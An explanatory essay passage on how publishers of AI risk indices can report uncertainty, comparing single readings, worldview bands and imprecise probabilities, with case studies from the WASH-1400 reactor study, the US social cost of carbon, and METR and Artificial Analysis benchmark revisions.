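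A worldview band runs from the index's lowest reading under any worldview to its highest. Better data barely narrow it, because most of its width comes from disagreement about takeoff. Adding a worldview can widen the band but never narrow it.

An imprecise probability describes the opinion of one person who thinks the evidence doesn't justify any exact figure. Philosophers represent it as a set of probabilities without weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion and together represent one person's beliefs. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, gives the example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. If asked how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, a person might naturally answer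 "somewhere between 10% and 80%". The philosopher Isaac Levi thought a definite figure can be arbitrary in such cases, and the statistician Peter Walley thought beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little evidence.

A worldview band covers the opinions of several groups, while an imprecise probability describes one person's uncertainty, and the two can differ in width. Suppose a minister won't name exact credences for the three takeoff times but gives each at least 10%. Her averaged readings run from 16.0 to 37.9, a narrower range than the band because she has ruled out being nearly certain of any takeoff time. If she ruled out nothing, her range would match the band, which may be why people confuse the two.

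Treating the band as a 90% interval implies credences that nobody chose. A reader who fits a bell curve to 11.5 and 42.9, with 5% of the probability beyond each end, will centre it on 27.2 and conclude that the chance of a reading above 40 is about 9%. But only a six-month takeoff can produce a reading above 40, and under that assumption the chance is 83% if all evidence scores from 45 to 55 are equally likely. So the 9% is right only for someone who gives a six-month takeoff a credence of about 11%.

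### The case for one number

The argument for a single number runs as follows:

1. An index is useful if people can compare its readings over time, check its forecasts and act on it.
2. Readings are comparable only if the publisher calculates the same thing each time, as it does for a single number under a fixed reference worldview.
3. Nobody can score a forecast unless the forecaster commits to a number.
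4. Many decisions depend on whether a reading is above or below a threshold, and a band can lie on both sides of it.
5. Therefore the publisher should print one number.

A band is harder to follow over time than a reading under one fixed worldview, so the point about comparison is sound. If the evidence score rises from 50 to 55 and the publisher adds a 15-year takeoff in the same year, the bottom of the band falls from 11.5 to 9.2, even though the reading under every worldview has risen.

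The argument about scoring applies only to forecasts, and an index score of 25 isn't a forecast. A common way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if nothing happens and 0.64 if the event occurs. A forecaster who gives a band from 1% to 90% could choose the better end afterwards and claim a score of 0.0001 if nothing happens or 0.01 if the event occurs. That is a good reason to reject unattributed bands, but if a publisher prints 0.1% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned forecasters, anyone can score both. The argument therefore supports publishing several attributed numbers as well as it supports publishing one. Scoring is also of little use for forecasts of human extinction, since nobody would be left to score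 them if it occurred.

### The case for a band

The opposing argument starts from the disagreement:

1. The level of the reading depends on a parameter that informed people dispute.
2. To print one number, the publisher has to pick one value for that parameter or a set of credences.
3. Readers who see only the number don't notice the choice and trust the figure more than the evidence warrants.
4. People who are too confident prepare for one outcome and stop looking for evidence about the others.
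5. Therefore the publisher should print the range.

The economist Charles Manski calls this kind of false confidence "incredible certitude". One of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which gives the US Congress a single figure for how much a bill will change the deficit over ten years, even when the effect depends on how millions of people will react. He argues that analysts can always get a more precise answer by making stronger assumptions, but people then have less reason to believe it. He prefers a wide range based on assumptions that most people find credible.

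A publisher that reports one number can name the reference worldview next to it, and a careful reader will notice the choice. However, others tend to drop the label when they quote the number. A band also involves a choice, because someone has to decide where it ends.

*Interval Based Composite Indicators* (Drago, 2017) proposes a compromise in which the publisher keeps the original value of a composite index and adds the range that different assumptions produce. Readers can then follow one figure over time and see how much it depends on the assumptions.

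### Wide bands, chosen ends and midpoints

A band from 1 to 90 rules out very little, and public guesses about AI catastrophe span a range almost as wide. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports estimates of about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. A band covering all four would run from 10% to 99.99%, but without Yampolskiy it would stop at 25%. They may not all mean the same thing by "catastrophe", and Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is making a wild guess.

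Replacing a band of 1 to 90 with a single 45 would hide how little agreement there is. The publisher can make the wide band more informative by stating how many people hold the views at each end and marking where most of the other views fall.

Publishers can also choose the ends of a band to suit themselves. A publisher of the invented index could drop the ten-year takeoff, add a one-month takeoff, and get a band of 25 to 48.6 from the same evidence and formula. This is as arbitrary as picking a convenient single number, and harder to spot because a wide band looks cautious. The best protection is a rule set in advance, such as including every takeoff time that at least a tenth of a named panel considers most likely.

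If the publisher prints only the ends of the band, many readers will probably take the midpoint as the answer. The midpoint gives half the weight to each of the two most extreme worldviews and none to the rest. For the invented index, the midpoint is 27.2, and adding a 15-year takeoff would lower it to 25.6. The midpoint of a band from 1% to 90% is 45.5%, about twice what Musk, Hinton or Amodei estimated.

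Elga has a more basic objection to using midpoints. Under the midpoint rule, someone whose probability for toothpaste is 10% to 80% should pay up to $45, but no more, for a ticket worth $100 if the next object is toothpaste. If the evidence is too thin to justify a probability of exactly 45%, it is also too thin to justify a price of exactly $45. In a later correction, Elga accepts the philosopher Sarah Moss's example of a person who follows the midpoint rule and makes a pattern of bets that no one with exact probabilities would make.

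### When a decision needs a threshold

The government in the earlier example will act if the index passes 30. It waits if it uses the reference reading of 25, but the band leaves it undecided. Threshold analysis reduces its decision to whether takeoff will last less than two years. But a minister who puts the probability of that somewhere between 10% and 80% still doesn't know what to do.

Elga argues that this is a fault in imprecise probabilities themselves. His example uses two bets, but the same amounts fit two government programmes. Emergency plans cost 10. They return 25 if takeoff is fast and nothing if it is slow. Training regulators also costs 10, but the returns are reversed. Funding both costs 20 and returns 25 in either case, a certain gain of 5.

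Suppose a minister can fund two programmes. Emergency plans are worth funding if the probability of a fast takeoff is above 40%, and training is worth funding if it is below 60%. A minister with an exact probability will always fund at least one, because every probability is above 40% or below 60%. With a range of 10% to 80%, each programme is worth funding at one end of the range but not at the other. If she is free to refuse any such programme, she can turn down one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, even though funding both would guarantee a gain.

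Elga considers several rules that would prevent this and rejects them all. The midpoint rule forbids refusing both programmes, but it makes her act as if she had an exact probability. Under another rule, she plans on Monday to accept Tuesday's programme if she refuses Monday's. Elga objects that Tuesday's choice has the same consequences whatever she did on Monday, so someone who cares only about those consequences has no reason to stick to the plan. He concludes that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities.

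Levi, whom Elga cites, had already accepted that a rational person may refuse both. On his view, an option is generally permissible if it is best according to at least one probability in the set, and a person need not use the same probability on both days. In the main reply to Elga, *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that he assumes overly strong principles of rationality and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable series of decisions.

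A government can solve this in practice by considering both programmes in the same budget. One cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst expected result is best. With a probability range of 10% to 80%, the worst expected result is a loss of 7.5 for the emergency plans alone, a loss of 5 for the training alone, 0 for neither and a gain of 5 for both. A minister following this rule would reject each programme if she considered them separately, but accept both if she considered them together. So imprecise probabilities can guide decisions, but the decision depends on which options she compares at one time.

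Elga's argument also concerns what one person should believe, and he allows that two people with the same evidence might reasonably hold different exact probabilities. His argument therefore doesn't rule out publishing both. If he is right, the minister needs a number of her own, but it doesn't follow that the publisher should choose it for her.

### How readers respond to ranges

Publishers often worry that a range will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Others also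 saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

The researchers pooled the results of the four online experiments. The table gives the effect of each format compared with an estimate on its own, in standard deviations:

| | Numeric range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
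| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

People noticed the uncertainty in both formats, but the range reduced trust much less. In the BBC experiment, readers who saw unemployment reported as 3.9%, with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%, considered the figure slightly less certain than readers who saw only 3.9%, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much.

In an experiment comparing eight formats, printing a range with its central estimate didn't significantly reduce trust in the number, but printing the range alone did. In another experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. The researchers suggest that readers couldn't judge whether a range was wide without more context. Readers of an unfamiliar AI index may have the same trouble, so a publisher can't rely on the width of a range to show how much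 disagreement there is.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care, with or without a range of 10% to 34%. The range may have slightly reduced trust in the number but didn't affect trust in its source. A further experiment with 2,309 people in the United Kingdom found similarly small effects for forecasts of deaths. This is encouraging for AI indices because they also concern the future.

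Other studies are less reassuring. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw one number did. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* summarises studies of environmental risks in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

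The two large sets of experiments tested ranges that came from statistical error, so they don't show how people would respond to a band produced by disagreement. Michael Smithson found in 1999 that people preferred two sources who agreed on a vague estimate to two who gave conflicting precise ones. A 2020 review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that error ranges tended to have positive or no effects on audiences, while disagreement among scientists tended to have negative ones. A worldview band will therefore probably reduce trust in the publisher more than an ordinary margin of error would. Some of that loss is appropriate, since people should rely less on a figure that experts dispute. If the publisher made the band look like a margin of error, it would keep readers' trust by misleading them about the dispute.

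On balance, a publisher should print one reading under a named reference worldview, with the worldview band next to it and a label on each end. The single reading lets people follow changes, and the experiment with eight formats suggests that including it makes the band easier to accept. The labels have to show that the band comes from disagreement, since readers can't tell that from its width.

### A reactor study with narrow error bands

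A range can also mislead by being too narrow. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of how likely nuclear reactors were to have serious accidents. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the final report, known as WASH-1400, in October 1975. No commercial reactor had had a core melt, and the largest reactors had operated for only about 300 reactor-years in total, so the analysts had to calculate the probability of one from possible failures of valves, pumps and people. They used event trees, which follow an initial fault forward to its possible consequences, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes.

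In its press release, the NRC called the report "a soundly based and impressive work". It announced that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and that someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. After critics objected and a congressman complained about the Executive Summary, the NRC appointed a seven-member review group that included critics and defenders of the study.

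Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the study's method but couldn't tell whether its estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the study had understated its error bands, but couldn't say by how much. They blamed poor data, bad statistics and the treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once.

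Common causes can make joint failures much more likely. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 uses, independently, both fail together once in a million uses. If one failure in ten instead has a cause that disables both, such as a fire, they fail together about once in 10,000 uses. An error band that allows only for mistakes in the pumps' individual failure rates would miss this hundredfold difference, just as a test of an AI index that varies only the weights misses the effect of takeoff speed.

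Reviewers disagreed about the level of risk, but those who thought the study's estimate too high also thought its error bands too narrow. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report by the contractor Science Applications on earlier critiques from the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that WASH-1400's average risk was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and its error bands too narrow by a factor of 13.

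In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary (Hendrie, 1979), which the reviewers thought could give readers "misplaced confidence" in the estimates. It also stopped regarding the study's figure for overall accident risk as reliable. When NRC staff surveyed how the agency had used the study, they found only a few cases in which it had played a substantive part in licensing, but most of the agency's correspondence about the study hadn't properly described the uncertainties (Lewis, 1979; this Lewis was an NRC lawyer, not the review group's chairman).

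The NRC kept the method and let its staff use the results to compare types of accident or design. The study had identified small leaks, disturbances in normal operation and human error as important sources of risk, and the reviewers complained that the NRC had paid too little attention to them. Two months after the NRC's statement, a combination of these problems caused the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and the study's comparisons between kinds of accident had proved more useful than its estimate of total risk.

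### The social cost of carbon

The US government tried publishing several figures side by side. The social cost of carbon, the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, depends heavily on the discount rate, which determines how much less a future loss counts than a present one. At a rate of r, a loss of D dollars in t years is worth

D / (1 + r)^t

today. A loss of $1,000 in 100 years is worth $138 today at 2%, $52 at 3% and $1.15 at 7%. Part of the dispute over the rate is about values and part is about evidence. The Heritage Foundation (2025) defends 7% as the long-run return on the New York Stock Exchange and describes 3% as closer to the return on bonds. A supporter of lower rates can answer that the people who suffer climate damage are mostly not the people who would collect those returns.

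A government working group published four values in 2021, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published three new ones in 2023. All are for a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars:

| Discount rate | Working group, 2021 | EPA, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14 | |
| 3% | $51 | |
| 3%, 95th percentile | $152 | |
| 2.5% | $76 | $120 |
| 2% | | $190 |
| 1.5% | | $340 |

The $152 figure is the estimated damage at a 3% discount rate if the climate and the economy respond unusually badly, so it belongs to a measurement interval. The other rows show averages under different discount rates, as a worldview band does.

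From its first report in 2010, the working group asked agencies to consider all four values but called the 3% average the central one. Politicians and reporters then quoted that figure alone. The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*, for example, gives a historical range of $42 to $190 for the official cost. The $42 is the 3% average from 2016 in 2007 dollars, and $51 is the same estimate adjusted for inflation. The $190 comes from the 2% row.

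The headline figure rose from $51 to $190, a factor of 3.7. Readers can separate the effect of the new models and data from that of the lower discount rate only because the agencies also published the other rows. At a discount rate of 2.5%, the new models and data raised the estimate from $76 to $120, a factor of about 1.6. The lower discount rate accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.4. The split is approximate because the EPA's method lets the rate change over time.

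Governments also lowered the figure by changing assumptions. The first Trump administration used discount rates of 3% and 7% and counted only damage within the United States, which reduced the cost to between about $1 and $7. According to ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric to Side Burner*, 2003 guidance required both rates and a domestic focus, and the Obama administration had departed from it because carbon dioxide has global effects.

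In 2025 the second Trump administration disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies not to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions except in the few cases, if any, where the law requires it. He argued that the uncertainties were too great and listed eight, including the discount rate. The administration also revoked the 2023 guidance behind the 2% rate and restored the 2003 version (EDGI, *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*).

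The EPA applied the new policy in June 2025, when it proposed repealing limits on power plants without pricing the climate damage (Chemnick, 2025, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*). In February 2026 it repealed the vehicle standards and the finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. President Trump announced savings of $1.3 trillion, but the official analysis also listed costs of hundreds of billions of dollars to more than $1.4 trillion (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs*). The announcement gave one number for the savings and left out the range of costs, which could exceed them.

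Clark's argument could apply to any index with a wide worldview band. But an agency that leaves climate damage out of its calculations treats it as zero, which is lower than every value in the table. Wide disagreement also doesn't always prevent a decision. Considering climate damage alone, a rule that costs $10 per tonne avoided is worthwhile in every row, and one that costs $400 is worthwhile in none, so an agency could decide both cases without settling the discount rate.

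## What to publish with the reading, and how to revise it

A label such as "if takeoff takes three years" fits in a headline, but most of what a publisher learns from testing an index doesn't. A sensitivity statement is a short text, printed beside the reading, that supplies the rest. For the invented index, the full statement could be:

> Version 1.0 of the AI risk index is 25 out of 100 if takeoff takes three years, and ranges from 12 to 43 under other informed views of takeoff. The evidence score is 50 out of 100. The index reduces it to 25 by assuming that AI will take three years to go from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability, and that institutions need three years to notice a danger and respond. The three-year takeoff is the middle of the three takeoff times below, and is a point of reference, not a forecast.

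| Takeoff takes | Reading | Range allowing for errors in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years (reference) | 25.0 | 22.5 to 27.5 |
| 6 months | 42.9 | 38.6 to 47.1 |
| 10 years | 11.5 | 10.4 to 12.7 |

> Takeoff time affects the reading most, followed by institutions' response time. With a three-year takeoff, a response time of one year gives a reading of 12.5, and six years gives 33.3. If the evidence and response time are unchanged from the published reading, the reading passes 30, the government's threshold for action, only if takeoff takes less than two years. The publisher did not vary the choice of indicators, their weights and anchors, or the formula, which treats a slow takeoff as nearly safe.

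A reader who rejects the three-year takeoff can use another row, and one who rejects all three can recalculate from the evidence score. The publisher has to give a reason for the reference worldview because readers will otherwise take it for a best guess. The reason here is that someone had to pick a row and the middle one is easiest to defend. That is a weak reason, but it is better to admit it than to invent a stronger one.

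The last paragraph is the least comfortable to write because it lists possible errors whose size nobody has measured. It may also be the most important, because someone who fears a gradual loss of control would reject the formula and therefore every row of the table.

METR published something close to a sensitivity statement for its time horizons in March 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists the main sources of uncertainty and estimates how much each one matters:

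| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent models' 50% time horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the test | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Shape of the curve fitted to the results | Down by up to 35% |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Small for most models, down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in the estimated length of tasks | Perhaps down 30%, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |
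| More complex statistical models | Not yet explored thoroughly |

METR's confidence intervals cover only the first row. Reasonable alternatives generally stay inside those intervals, but most of them lower the estimate, which the intervals alone don't show. Fitting a curve can also lower a model's estimated time horizon when its record improves. In a check in the same post, METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, and Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed the 50% line earlier.

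### What the first line leaves behind

Many people will read only the first line and never reach the statement. Globaïa opens its observatory with an "autonomous work horizon" of about 17 hours, and mentions only further down that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The label is also misleading. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that the figure is in hours of human work and isn't the length of time an AI can work independently.

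MIT headlines its summary of the Delphi survey with the 18 risks that reach a 10% probability of catastrophe, but gives the condition, "under current trajectories", only in the sentence below. A headline of about the same length could have given both results: 18 risks without new safeguards and five with them.

A table of conditional readings has a milder version of this weakness, because people read from the top. The first figure in the invented index's table would be 42.9 if the table started with the six-month takeoff, or 11.5 if it started with the ten-year takeoff. Putting the reference row first breaks the numerical order but makes the first figure match the headline.

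A ranked bar chart shows how far the reading moves when the publisher changes one input at a time, with the longest bar on top. The bars for the invented index would be 31 points long for takeoff time, 21 for response time and 5 for errors in the evidence. A hurried reader can see from the top bar that takeoff time matters most, but not whether the index is high or low, so the chart is more useful to researchers choosing what to study than to the public. The publisher should also label the ends of each bar with the values it tried ("10 years", "6 months"), because a wider range of values makes a longer bar.

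Readers who only glance at an interactive tool see just its default setting, and a screenshot of any other setting can circulate without an explanation. Printing the chosen values inside the image would help. MIT's interactive chart also helpfully marks each risk twice, with a filled symbol for the baseline and an outlined one for the mitigated scenario, and joins the two with a line. This lets a single image show that the result depends on the scenario.

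The table is the best of these to print beside a headline, because even its top row shows a reading with the assumption behind it. The chart and the tool can go further down the page.

### Explaining a change between editions

Suppose that a year later the evidence score has risen from 50 to 55, and that the publisher has also shortened the reference takeoff time from three years to two. The published reading goes from 25 to 33. To explain the rise, the publisher calculates the two combinations that it never published:

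| | Takeoff takes 3 years | Takeoff takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence score 50 | 25 (last year's reading) | 30 |
| Evidence score 55 | 27.5 | 33 (this year's reading) |

The new evidence alone would have raised the reading by 2.5 points, and the new assumption alone would have raised it by 5. The remaining 0.5 points come from combining the two, because each point of evidence counts for more under the assumption of faster takeoff.

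The same split works for any index that multiplies an evidence score E by a factor k. Here k is L / (L + T), which goes from 0.5 to 0.6. If E and k are last year's values and Δ stands for the change since then, the reading changes by

kΔE + EΔk + ΔEΔk = 0.5 × 5 + 50 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.1 = 2.5 + 5 + 0.5

If three inputs changed, there could be seven terms instead of three. Few readers would want all seven, so the publisher could report the effect of the evidence separately and group the other terms.

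The publisher should report the 2.5-point rise from new evidence first, in its own sentence: "New evidence raised the index from 25 to 27.5. We now also assume a shorter takeoff, which brings the reading to 33." A reader who still expects a three-year takeoff can accept the first sentence and ignore the second. If the publisher printed only the 33, that reader would probably think the world had become much more dangerous in a year.

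The difference matters most near a threshold. The government in the example acts when the reading passes 30. Its plans would start at 33 but not at 27.5, so they would start because the publisher changed its mind. That could be the right outcome if the publisher had good reasons, but ministers should know that they are acting on those reasons.

A publisher may change an assumption in response to evidence, for instance by shortening the assumed takeoff after reading METR's assessment of Anthropic. Because informed people dispute what that assessment implies about takeoff, the publisher's inference still counts as an assumption until the parameter meets the conditions for joining the evidence score. The publisher can explain the inference, and some readers will find it convincing.

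Last year's reading also needs recalculating. With a two-year takeoff it would have been 30 instead of 25, so the new series rises from 30 to 33. The old series rises from 25 to 27.5, which is also a 10% increase. Comparing 25 with 33 mixes the two series and gives a 32% increase, which is wrong under either assumption.

### When the ruler changes

Claude Opus 5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in August 2026 with a score of 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, after the index moved to version 4.3, Claude Opus 5 scored 51, and the new leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 53. The top score fell by ten points even though the new leaders were better models. The version changes had lowered Claude Opus 5's score by 12 points, while the best model had improved by two.

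A risk index that used the top score as an indicator, with a weight of 10% and anchors at 0 and 100, would have fallen by one point in September, although on a consistent scale it would have risen by 0.2.

The firm had good reason to make the changes, because a test can't measure progress once the best models pass nearly every question. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test in version 4.2 for this reason, and version 4.3 added harder tasks. Globaïa estimates that version 4.3 alone lowered almost every score by about six points. An overhaul in January had already cut top scores from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*.

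Artificial Analysis re-scores old models when it changes the index. A publisher who can't do that may be tempted to convert the old scores with a factor taken from models that it tested under both versions. The scores in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), from July, show the difficulty when set beside the later ones:

| Model | July or August 2026 | September 2026, version 4.3 | Share of score kept |
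|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | 42 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | 38 | 75% |

The harder tests reduced the weaker models' scores by a larger percentage. An old model with a score of 40 would get 32 using the factor for Claude Opus 5 and 30 using the one for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the true value might be lower still. A converted series is better than an unexplained jump, but the publisher should mark which values it converted.

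Version numbers help only if readers know what they mean. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine dated versions for 2026 up to November. Version 4.1.1 changed the AI models that grade answers, and scores rose slightly. Version 4.3 lowered nearly all scores by several points without changing the first digit. Version 5.0 replaced several tests and gave all four categories equal weights. A risk index could reserve the first digit for changes that break comparisons with the past, including any change of reference worldview, and state the size of the break in points. Anyone who republishes a score should include the version too. In an online gallery of models, Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* gives both the index version and the date of the data.

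On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its time horizon estimates. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, and its software had wrongly penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. If a risk index scored time horizons linearly from zero to 40 hours and gave them a weight of 10%, a cut from 15 hours to 12 would lower the index by 0.75 points. METR recalculated all the models because correcting only the newest would have made AI seem to get worse.

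METR also keeps its old and new series side by side. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how the set of tasks grew from 170 to 228 in January. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still offers the original series, which covers models from 2019 to November 2025, and includes a dated list of changes. The overlap lets readers see how much of a difference in results comes from the tasks and how much from the models.

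An overlap is even more useful for the Forecasting Research Institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook, because its membership changes whenever a new model reaches the top. Suppose its four forecasts for 2050 at launch were 1.5%, 5.5%, 6.5% and 7.5% (the middle two are invented to fit the median of 6%), and a new model that forecasts 3% replaces the one that forecasts 7.5%. The median drops to 4.25% even though nothing has made a catastrophe less likely.

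The new model may be a better forecaster, so the lower figure could be an improvement. The publisher can run both sets of models for a few weeks and print both medians so that readers can judge. If the old set's median rose from 6% to 6.2% in that time and the new set's median was 4.4% at the end, news raised the forecast by 0.2 percentage points and the change of models lowered it by 1.8. These overlaps can't continue indefinitely, because developers retire their models. Artificial Analysis had to replace two AI graders for this reason while version 4.0 was in use.

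To recompute past editions, a publisher needs the raw data and settings from each one. The COINr software from *Sensitivity analysis* stores all the construction choices with the data and can rebuild the index when a choice changes. The publisher should also keep the original readings online, because people may have acted on them and because readers can't check how the publisher's past judgements turned out from recalculated values alone.

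### Striking figures and safe bands

An index gets more attention when its reading is alarming or changing. Suppose the evidence score of the invented index stays at 50 for three years while the publisher shortens the reference takeoff time by six months each year, from three years to a year and a half. The reading rises from 25 to 27.3, 30 and then 33.3. The publisher gets three headlines about rising danger, and the index passes the government's threshold in the third year, all without a false number being published. An industry group that wanted a low reading could assume a ten-year takeoff instead and publish 11.5.

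Publishers may also be tempted to make bands too wide, because a band from 5 to 95 will almost never be wrong, but readers learn little from it. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for overlapping substantially, although the second model came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. METR's intervals are wide because it has few long tasks, and the honest way to narrow them is to add more. Doubling the number of tasks that take at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, helped reduce the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

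A scoring rule can remove much of the incentive to make the measurement interval too wide. Statisticians score a 90% interval by adding its width to 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, and lower scores are better. Suppose the publisher gives the evidence score a 90% interval of 45 to 55, and corrected data later put it at 56. The interval scores 10 + 20 × 1 = 30. An interval of 20 to 80 would have scored 60, even though it contains the true value. Over many editions, a publisher can expect the best score by stating the interval it believes.

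This doesn't work for the worldview band, because no later measurement shows which reading was correct. The band's only protection is a rule for which worldviews to include.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to fix the assumptions in advance. Before collecting the year's data, the publisher posts the reference worldview, the list of other worldviews and the date of the next review. This prevents it from choosing a takeoff time after seeing which one makes the better headline. But it may have to print a reading based on an assumption it no longer believes. It can soften this by announcing the new value immediately and showing both readings until the review, with the old one still in the headline. A fixed rule also doesn't stop a publisher from picking a striking value at the start.

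Open code and data let outsiders find mistakes and try other assumptions. METR publishes both, and one outsider used them to reanalyse its time horizons in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. A statistician who works with METR agreed in the comments with part of the method and had independently taken the same approach. But according to another comment, the public files have only one figure for the length of each task, which is too little to learn much about the errors in those lengths.

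Publishing test tasks can also make the measurement less reliable. In 2025 the best models had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of those tasks were public, so a company could have trained its models on similar ones, perhaps without meaning to. Removing the public tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's estimate from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on those tasks, and Anthropic said it hadn't. METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect an estimate. In version 4.3 of its index, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 40% to 45%. An index publisher can reasonably disclose the formula, weights and past readings while keeping test questions secret, but then outsiders have to trust the scores.

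An outside audit can partly replace that trust if the auditors see the private material and can publish what they find. Audits are slow and need specialists, and a publisher who pays for one may choose auditors it expects to be friendly. The audit's scope matters as much as who does it, because a team that tests only weights and missing data could approve the invented index without asking about takeoff. The publisher should ask the auditors to choose at least some of the assumptions they test, and should publish their objections even if it disagrees.

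A panel that includes sceptics directly addresses the choice of worldviews. It probably won't agree on a reference value, just as the two sides didn't in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. This matters less than it might seem, because the index's publisher needs each side's own numbers, not a compromise. The panel should also approve the wording of the sensitivity statement, since each side will notice if the text makes its view look eccentric.

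The work mostly takes people's time. If the median hours on each side were typical, the 22 participants in that project spent about 1,200 hours between them. A small publisher can't do that every year, but it could ask three people from each camp to spend an hour giving their values for takeoff time and response time, then print the six pairs. Whoever picks the six people still has some control over the ends of the band, so the publisher should name the six, or at least explain how it found them.
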